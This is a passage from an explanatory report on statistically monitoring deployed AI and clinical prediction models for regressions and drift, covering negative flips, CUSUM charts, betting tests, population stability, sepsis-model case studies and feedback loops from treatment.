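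For continuous monitoring, Li uses anchors, which are old answers that people have scored. The current judge regularly rescores them. The answers and the human scores stay fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. Suppose the council's judge gives 200 anchors an average of 0.80 in January and 0.70 in June. If the assistant's average also falls by 0.10, the stricter judge probably explains the whole drop.

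Li tested this on about 1,500 scored answers from AI assistants, using two real changes of judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. With 200 anchors, and one re-scored for every five new answers, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 new answers, it detected the replacement in only four.

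The other change told the original judge to mark more strictly, which lowered most average scores by between 0.04 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also contained a real decline in the system. In the other ten, it identified only a change in the system. Detection was fairly slow, with a median delay of 370 answers for the stricter judge and 498 for the more generous one.

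Anchors also go out of date. An adviser who marked "£150 a week" as correct in January would mark it wrong in April if the rule had changed in between. If the judge works from current guidance, its score will differ from the old human score, and the judge will seem to have changed when only the rule has. The council needs to review its anchors whenever the rules change.

### Negative flips

With reliable scores, the council can compare two versions case by case. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example, the open model Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen 3, chose the howler monkey.

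Suppose the council runs 1,000 cases on both versions of its assistant:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/850, or 4.7%. Both definitions are reasonable, but anyone comparing published rates needs to know which one each rate uses.

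The new version has a net gain of 20 cases. To see whether chance could explain the gain, the council can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 100 cases where the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of those cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

χ² = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

The *p*-value is about 0.046, just under the usual 5% threshold. An unpaired test would treat 85% and 87% as results on two unrelated sets of questions, which would give the 2-point difference a standard error of about 1.55 points and a *p*-value of about 0.20. Pairing helps because both versions are tested on the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

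The evidence is still weak. An exact coin-toss (binomial) calculation gives a p-value of 0.057, on the other side of the threshold, but that difference would be a poor basis for the decision. The council would need about 2,000 cases with the paired test, or about 4,700 for each version without pairing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

A net gain also does not make the 40 new errors acceptable, so somebody should read them all. Sixty better answers would outweigh 40 clumsy sentences, but not 40 answers that told eligible people not to claim.

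### How many flips are noise

Some of the 40 flips would have happened without an update. If correctness differs between repeated runs 3.1% of the time, as Wang and colleagues found through the APIs, running the old version twice on the same 1,000 cases would produce about 31 changed results, including 15 or 16 negative flips. The council should run this check before it interprets the 40 flips.

Repeated runs also show which individual cases have changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, to two pairs of small open models. Cacioli divided the change in each question's pass rate by an estimate of its random error, and counted the change as reliable if the result was beyond ±1.96. Psychologists use the same index to decide whether a patient has really improved.

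| Update | Change in average score | Questions that improved | Questions that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The average gains were modest because much larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that appeared to change in the single runs, 83 had not changed reliably in the repeated runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably.

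These counts of reliable changes are probably too high. Cacioli applied one error estimate to all the questions. The many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong have almost no random error, so they lowered the estimate enough that a move from five correct answers in ten to seven counted as reliable. For a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a gap at least that large about half the time. At least half of the changed questions moved by five or more answers out of ten, which chance would rarely cause. However, when Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the data often showed as many declines as the Qwen pair had.

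*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes the usual ways developers try to prevent negative flips: training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model and choosing between the two answers. An organisation that rents its model can use only the last of these, and only until the provider shuts the old version down. It would also need to know which questions to send to the old model. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

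### Marginlab's daily coding tracker

Marginlab, an independent group, tests Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every day and publishes the results. Its stated aim, quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, is to detect statistically significant declines. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, which has a public set of 731 programming problems in four languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. Marginlab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so it tests the whole system that customers get.

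The tracker runs 50 tasks a day. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent runs, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a pass rate of 56%, this is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/50), or about 14 percentage points. A result anywhere from 42% to 70% is therefore compatible with no change. The margin falls to about 5.2 points for a week of runs and 2.6 points for four weeks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker later used slightly lower thresholds of 4.8 and 2.3 points for those periods. The tracker's maker conceded on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that the daily figures were not very useful and the weekly ones were more sensitive.

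At the end of January 2026, Marginlab reported a statistically significant decline over the previous month. The pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% across 655 runs. The standard error of the 54% figure is 1.95 points, so a fall of 4 points is about 2 standard errors (*p* ≈ 0.04). This calculation assumes that the baseline is exact, but one critic on Hacker News objected that it was also a measurement with its own uncertainty. If the baseline rested on another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.74 points and the fall would be only about 1.5 standard errors (*p* ≈ 0.14), which is weak evidence of a decline.

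A member of the Claude Code team replied in the same discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. That fault is unlikely to explain the whole decline. A fall of 4 points over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes. If all 26 were lost in the 100 to 150 runs of those two or three days, the pass rate on those days would have dropped by 17 to 26 points, which should have been visible in the daily results.

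A co-author of the original SWE-bench advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs of each would reduce the daily margin of error to about 2.5 points. But the tracker's maker put the API price of 50 tasks at $100 to $150, so 1,500 runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. It is cheaper to run 50 tasks a day and wait for the results to accumulate, but an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 54% requires about 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after it. The second batch alone would take 48 days.

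If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks every day, Marginlab might reduce these numbers by pairing, that is, comparing each task's results before and after a suspected change. The formula exaggerates the noise in that case, because some tasks nearly always pass and others nearly always fail. Other factors increase the noise. For example, all of one day's runs may share the same overloaded servers, so they are not fully independent. Some people in the discussion wanted to average out such effects, while others replied that a customer who gets worse code at busy times would want to know.

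### Testing every day

A daily test with a 5% threshold has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days if nothing changes and the tests are independent. Li found a similar effect in simulations of a common monitoring method, which repeats a standard test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

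A tester could divide the 5% among the 30 days, but that would widen the daily margin for Marginlab's tracker from 14 points to about 22, and the tester would still be judging each day alone. A small, lasting decline may never stand out on any single day, and the evidence for it builds up only when the tester combines the days.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating language model monitoring as change-point detection, a branch of statistics that developed in factory quality control. The tester chooses a score to follow, such as the error or refusal rate, and sets an alarm threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection.

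### CUSUM charts

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is a standard method. To watch for a decline, the tester first expresses each day's result as a number of standard deviations below the baseline:

*z*ₜ = (baseline − result on day *t*) / σ

The chart then keeps a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The tester subtracts the allowance *k* every day so that small random dips don't accumulate, and never lets the total *S* fall below zero, so that a good month can't hide a later decline. The tester raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting *k* to half the shift the tester wants to detect quickly. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, it uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

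Take a tracker with 50 tasks a day, a baseline of 56% and a σ of 7 points. In this invented run, performance gets worse from day 4:

| Day | Pass rate | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 60% | −0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 46% | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.86 | 1.93 |
| 7 | 44% | 1.71 | 3.14 |
| 8 | 52% | 0.57 | 3.21 |
| 9 | 46% | 1.43 | 4.14 |
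| 10 | 44% | 1.71 | 5.36 (alarm) |

No single day is 14 points below the baseline, so the daily test would not have detected the decline. The chart reaches its limit on day 10, a week after it began.

The chapter compares the average wait for an alarm on a CUSUM chart with the wait on a simpler chart that signals only when a single result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. Both charts can signal a rise or a fall. The second column gives each shift in percentage points for the tracker above.

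| Shift in standard deviations | Shift for this tracker | Simple chart: days to alarm | CUSUM: days to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 points | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 7 points | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 points | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 points | 2 | 3 |

The CUSUM chart detects small declines much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so some testers run both charts. The CUSUM chart would still take more than five weeks on average to detect a fall of 3.5 points, about the size of the one Marginlab reported.

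These figures assume that the tester knows the true baseline. If the recorded baseline is half a standard deviation too high, an unchanged system will look like one that has declined by that amount, and the chart will give a false alarm about every 38 days. A baseline measured over four days has a standard error of half a standard deviation. Collecting more results before monitoring starts is probably the easiest improvement to make.

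Whoever runs the test must choose the limit *h*. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risk of disease, tried three limits on 48 simulated runs with a known shift. Doubling the lowest limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while the number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The doubled limit looks better for this system, though a hospital might prefer the lower one if a missed shift could injure someone.

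### Tests that remain valid at every look

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, whereas an always-valid test limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the tester checks the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a family of these tests, which let the tester stop at any time and for any reason without invalidating the result.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. Suppose 6% of the council's answers were wrong at approval, and it wants to know if the rate has doubled to 12%. It starts with an imaginary £1. Each time an adviser checks an answer, the council multiplies the pot by the probability of that result under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the old one:

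- after a wrong answer, 0.12/0.06 = 2
- after a right answer, 0.88/0.94 ≈ 0.936

Each wrong answer doubles the pot and each right answer multiplies it by 0.936, so about ten right answers cancel the gain from one wrong answer. If the error rate is still 6%, the bet is fair, because 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a pot built from fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The council can therefore raise the alarm at £20 and keep its overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if it checks the pot after every answer for years. If the error rate has doubled from the start, the pot will reach £20 after roughly 120 checked answers.

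The betting test is slow to detect a decline that starts late. The pot shrinks while the system works well, and after 500 answers at the old error rate it will typically hold a tiny fraction of a penny. If performance then gets worse, the bets must first win back everything the pot has lost. The council could start a new pot each month, but every new pot carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm. A CUSUM chart avoids the delay because its total never falls below zero. It is therefore more practical for a system that will run for years, while the betting test is well suited to the weeks after an update.

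Li uses a betting test to detect a changed judge, and compared it with a classical chart tuned beforehand to keep false alarms rare. On the answers from AI assistants, the chart detected the more generous judge in 8% of runs, and the betting test detected it in 97%.

### Declines that an average hides

All these methods can miss a decline if the tester tracks only one overall score. Suppose 90% of the council's enquiries are in English and 10% are in Welsh, and the assistant answers 90% of each correctly. After an update, accuracy rises to 92% in English and falls to 72% in Welsh. Overall accuracy is still 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, so a CUSUM chart of it would show no change, although the error rate for Welsh enquiries has almost tripled.

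Both updates that Cacioli studied had losses of this kind. Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology, but it got worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Qwen 3 got worse in law.

Li simulated a mild decline in one quality of the answers on one topic. A test that pooled the topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of all answers. A test that followed each topic separately detected it with the same amount of scoring.

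The usual remedy is to divide the suite into slices, or groups of similar cases. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues that one failed case reveals too little about a language-model system and the overall average is too coarse, so the test should fail if any slice falls below its threshold. Its software forms the slices automatically, runs a few cases from each on the new version, and uses logs of the system's behaviour to rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Testing slices in this order found the affected ones sooner than testing them in random order. The paper tried this only on agents that repair software, where detailed logs are common. A council can begin with groupings it already understands, such as language, type of benefit and whether the claimant is a carer.

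Sample size is also a problem for small slices. With 100 Welsh cases, a fall from 90% to 72% is more than three standard errors even without pairing, but a fall to 85% is only about one. The council should therefore make Welsh cases a larger share of the test than they are of enquiries, and weight them by their share of enquiries when it calculates the overall score.

Testing more slices also produces more false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises this problem for hospitals that track many measures at once. With ten independent slices and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Li divides the permitted risk among 30 combinations of topic and quality, so each pot has to reach 300 times its starting value instead of ten times. The higher bar makes each test less sensitive, which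 is a reason to test only a few slices that matter.

An average also gives every mistake the same weight. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) contrast a badly rewritten note, which the user can fix, with an account action that nobody authorised. They recommend assigning a penalty to ordinary errors and setting hard limits on severe ones, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking a limit.

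## When the world changes and the model does not

A regression suite is little use for checking a fixed prediction model. If a hospital runs the same 1,000 old cases through the same risk formula every year, the score will stay the same, however much its patients, treatments and record-keeping have changed. The hospital needs new cases to detect a decline in accuracy, but it often learns their outcomes late, and staff who act on a prediction may change the outcome that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

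### Three kinds of change

Let *x* be what the model knows about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and *y* the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* sorts changes by which probabilities move:

- **Data drift**, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(*x*), the mix of patients. P(*y*|*x*), the risk for a patient with given characteristics, stays the same. For example, a hospital starts to see more older patients, but the risk at each age is what it was.
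- **Label shift** is a change in P(*y*), how common the outcome is, while patients who have the outcome look the same as before. More patients have flu in winter, with the same symptoms as in summer.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(*y*|*x*). For example, a better treatment halves the risk of death for patients with the same test results.

After pure data drift, the formula is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but the average error rises if the model is less accurate for the new patients. Label shift changes how far staff can trust an alert. Suppose a model detects 80% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If the share of patients with flu falls from 10% to 2%, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 47% to 14%, while the AUROC stays the same. After concept drift, the formula itself is out of date, and someone has to re-estimate it.

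Real events often change a model's inputs, how common each outcome is and how the two are related, all at once. COVID-19 brought hospitals different patients, made lung infections more common and changed what a fever was likely to mean.

### The population stability index

A hospital can measure data drift straight away, because it has the inputs as soon as the model runs. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital sorts patients into groups and compares each group's share at approval, *p*ᵢ, with its share now, *q*ᵢ:

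PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and a value above 0.25 as a major change.

Suppose older patients rise from 20% to 30% of cases:

PSI = (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ 0.041 + 0.013 ≈ 0.05

That is well below the alert level. But if the model is wrong about 20% of older patients and 5% of the others, its overall error rate has risen from 8% to 9.5%, or 150 more errors per 10,000 patients.

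The index can also give a false alarm. If older patients rise from 20% to 40% of cases, it reaches about 0.20, but if the model is wrong about 8% of patients in both groups, the overall error rate is still 8%. A hospital that knows each group's error rate would do better to average those rates, weighted by the groups' new shares, as in the forecast for a council's benefits assistant. This fails if the risks within each group have changed too.

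*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift test that uses both the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, while the model's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly changed. The average may have hidden a decline in one finding, since scores for single findings changed more than the averages in the team's simulated drifts.

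The test also needed a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of men, samples of 500 images never gave a *p*-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, the test reached significance only after a 40% increase. A small hospital might need months to take that many X-rays. Kore and colleagues still recommend drift tests where correct diagnoses are slow or expensive to obtain, to signal when to pay for an accuracy check.

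### Sepsis models in US hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 when researchers tested it at a large academic centre. It missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. These figures are evidence that the model transferred badly to new hospitals, but they do not show that it got worse over time.

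The pandemic offers better evidence of change over time. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

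Part of the jump in the percentage came from cancelled operations, which left the hospitals with fewer and sicker patients, and the rest came from additional alerts. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the percentage would still have risen to 14%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but correct alerts can also overwhelm a ward.

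Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while the first version ran silently in the background. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The comparison left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

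Even after local tuning, the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would need an alert threshold of 14 and another would need 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Each hospital therefore needs its own baseline. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

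### Ranking and risk over several years

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which its makers usually leave unstated. Studies that follow models for years suggest that discrimination and calibration can deteriorate at different times. Discrimination, which the AUROC measures, is the ability to rank patients by risk. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. If a model began to predict twice the correct risk for every patient, its ranking and AUROC would not change, but far more patients would cross the alert threshold.

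*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives results before deployment, in the first six months of use and after that. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, so high risks are overestimated and low risks are underestimated.

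| What the system predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the intensive care and sepsis systems, calibration slipped within the first six months while the AUROC barely changed, so someone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem. In the scan-based system, ranking, which the AUROC measures, also declined early. Calibration tended to be worse in periods when more inputs were missing or late, such as blood results that had not come back when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics had little to do with the decline in calibration. These are correlations from four anonymous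 systems, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

Other long studies also found that calibration changed more than ranking, but not always enough to matter. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the benefit of acting on the predictions, net of harms, did not fall significantly. Alerts did not surge during COVID-19. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a company that develops such models, and they ran the tests on stored records, which may have been tidier than live data.

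In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 survey data still had an AUC of 0.850 in 2024, down from 0.864. But by then there were only 79 actual cases for every 100 it predicted.

Errors caused by changes in the world can be easy to correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. The link with death changed significantly for 15 of 37 patient characteristics, even after adjustment for the others. But many of these changes cancelled out, and the model predicting death still ranked patients well. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths in the last fifth of the period. An analyst can correct that by re-estimating one number, the baseline risk, without rebuilding the model.

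A change can also stop a model from running at all. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that two of them stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change to the technical infrastructure had cut off the images. The team noticed because it gets a weekly email with the number of runs. An accuracy test would have had no outputs to score, so it is worth counting runs as well.

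### The claim that 91% of models degrade

People often repeat that 91% of AI models get worse over time. The figure comes from simulated deployments on historical data in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

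In each simulated deployment, the researchers trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They then calculated:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training

The paper reports degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations but does not state how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count. The 91% may therefore include both models whose error rose by a few per cent and models that failed completely.

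The result is reasonable evidence that forecasts of this kind tend to get worse if nobody retrains the model. A hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely its sepsis model is to decline, because 26 of the 32 datasets were about flights or shares and none of the models made diagnoses. The 128 combinations are also not independent of each other, since four models shared each dataset and the 11 shares presumably rose and fell together to some extent.

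A less quoted but probably more useful finding is that, on the same data, a neural network's error grew sharply after a year of good performance, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues therefore suggest testing how well a model stays accurate over time before choosing it, which any organisation with several years of records could do.

### Outcomes that arrive late

In Kopanitsa's four systems, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming an outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. In the Swedish mammography trial, interval cancers took up to two years to appear.

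Scoring the model too early biases the result. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. After ten days, the hospital knows that some patients have returned, but it cannot yet count anyone as having stayed out for the full 30 days. The hospital should score only patients whose 30 days are over, so the full effect of a sudden decline in the model's accuracy takes at least a month to appear.

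A hospital can shorten the wait by using an earlier outcome, such as return within 30 days instead of 90. But the relation between the two outcomes can also drift. If a new clinic prevents early returns but not later ones, the model will seem to have changed for reasons unrelated to the 90-day outcome.

It can also monitor missing and late inputs, which are visible immediately. This takes little effort, but it measures the quality of the data, which is only weak evidence of the quality of the predictions.

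The hospital can pay experts to supply the correct answers for a sample of cases when it might otherwise never learn them. Some software clears chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist, so nobody would routinely discover a missed tumour. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Radiologists would probably find errors faster by reading the images the model was least certain about, but the error rate in that sample would overstate the overall rate unless someone corrected for the selection.

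### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Suppose the model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 40 of them would return without extra help. Staff give all 100 a follow-up appointment, which prevents half of the returns, so only 20 patients come back. The share of alerts that look correct has fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed and the hospital is using it well. In the records, the 20 patients who stayed well because of the appointment look the same as false alarms.

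This also makes trends hard to interpret. The model's measured accuracy falls if staff come to trust it and act on more of its alerts, and recovers if they begin to ignore it.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains why the hospital would get misleading results if it left out the treated patients. Staff treat the patients with high scores, so the untreated group consists disproportionately of patients with low scores. The hospital would learn little from that group about how well the model works for high-scoring patients, who matter most.

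Acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look good. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the unit offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts lower survival for the next patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model can stay accurate while its use does harm, and that a fall in discrimination (how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients) may be a sign of benefit.

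The 2026 test of Epic's model could have a milder form of this problem. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do so, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version went live, so the effect was probably small.

Treatment may also explain part of Kopanitsa's result. The two systems whose calibration worsened most were the ones that prompted ward staff to act. If staff prevented some of the outcomes among patients with high scores, the calibration slope would fall even if the model had correctly predicted what would have happened without their action. But the outcomes hardly became rarer, which counts against a large effect.

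Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several remedies.

**Randomising treatment.** The hospital gives the appointment to 80 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen at random. If 8 of the other 20 return, the hospital can estimate that 40 of the 100 would have returned without the appointment, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64%). This method leaves 20 high-risk patients without an appointment. That might be acceptable if there are too few appointments for everyone, but no hospital could withhold treatment for sepsis.

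**Adjusting for who got treated.** Analysts estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the records and use it in the same way. The hospital doesn't have to withhold care from anyone, but it first needs time to learn how staff respond to the model. The method also assumes that the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and that some patients of every kind go untreated. The more accurate the model is, the more likely staff are to follow it every time, leaving no untreated patients for comparison.

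**Looking for overconfident predictions.** If the model predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment, analysts can compare the patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received. They look for groups in which the predictions are too extreme. This method needs no weighting, but its results are harder to interpret, and an alarm may reflect a fault the model had from the start.

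Feng and colleagues tested these methods with CUSUM charts on simulated patients in twelve scenarios. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected a decline fastest in some scenarios and was among the slowest in others. Of the corrected methods, the search for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful. Randomising treatment did not always speed up detection. The simulations covered only one kind of model, so a hospital would have to run its own before choosing a method.

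### The case for formal hypothesis tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, published in June 2025, argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Its reasoning is roughly this:

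1. Clinicians mostly check models by hand, now and then, and on averages. They may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients.
2. An informal check has no known rate of false alarms or missed declines, so nobody can say how much a reassuring result is worth.
3. Hypothesis tests control these rates under stated assumptions, and others can repeat them.
4. A change in the data and a loss of performance are different events, so each needs its own test.

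The test for a change in the data starts from the assumption that the old and new patients come from the same distribution. The main test for a loss of performance starts from this one:

H₀: *M*(before) − *M*(now) ≤ τ

*M* is a measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest drop in *M* the hospital will tolerate. A second test checks whether *M*(now) is still above a fixed minimum. The first test compares performance with the baseline and the second with the specification, the two parts of expected behaviour. If the data have changed, the hospital tests performance, and if performance has fallen, it looks for the patients affected.

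Separating the two questions seems right, given the examples with older patients, but answering the second requires many known outcomes. Suppose the error rate has risen from 8% to 9.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 4,400 patients with known outcomes from each period. If it tolerates an increase of one percentage point and wants to show that the actual increase is larger, it needs about 39,000 from each period. Repeating the test every month also requires sequential methods to control false alarms.

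A clear statistical difference can be harmless here, as it can in tests of language models' outputs. If older patients rise from 20% to 21% of cases, a test with 100,000 patients from each period will almost certainly detect the change, but the error rate in the earlier example would rise only from 8% to 8.15%.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of monitoring two models that read chest X-rays. The team altered the numbers inside the models in six ways that, by construction, left every output practically unchanged. A test of those internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a test of the outputs never did. The team also altered the images, for example by blurring or rotating them. The shift in the average predicted probabilities best predicted the loss of accuracy, as measured by the error in those probabilities, but a test of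 the internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUROC. Both models fell short of the quality that the team had required in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about what alarms mean than about which monitor to buy.

The proposal can partly address this objection, because a hospital would test performance before concluding that anything was wrong. However, the hospital would still have to run that test after every harmless alarm.

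The effect of treatment is a more serious difficulty, because a hypothesis test limits errors from chance but does not remove bias. In the example of the follow-up appointments, the share of correct alerts in the records fell from 40% to 20%. Including more patients would only make the test more likely to indicate, wrongly, that the model had failed. The proposal leaves the causal analysis of failures to future work. Until a hospital has corrected for the effect of treatment, by one of the methods that Feng and colleagues describe or another, it should not retire a model because a formal test indicates that its alerts have become less accurate.

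## How often language models change, in use and on upgrade

Unlike a hospital that owns its prediction model, a council that rents a language model may not know when the model changes. The council would therefore like to know how many unexpected changes to plan for each year.

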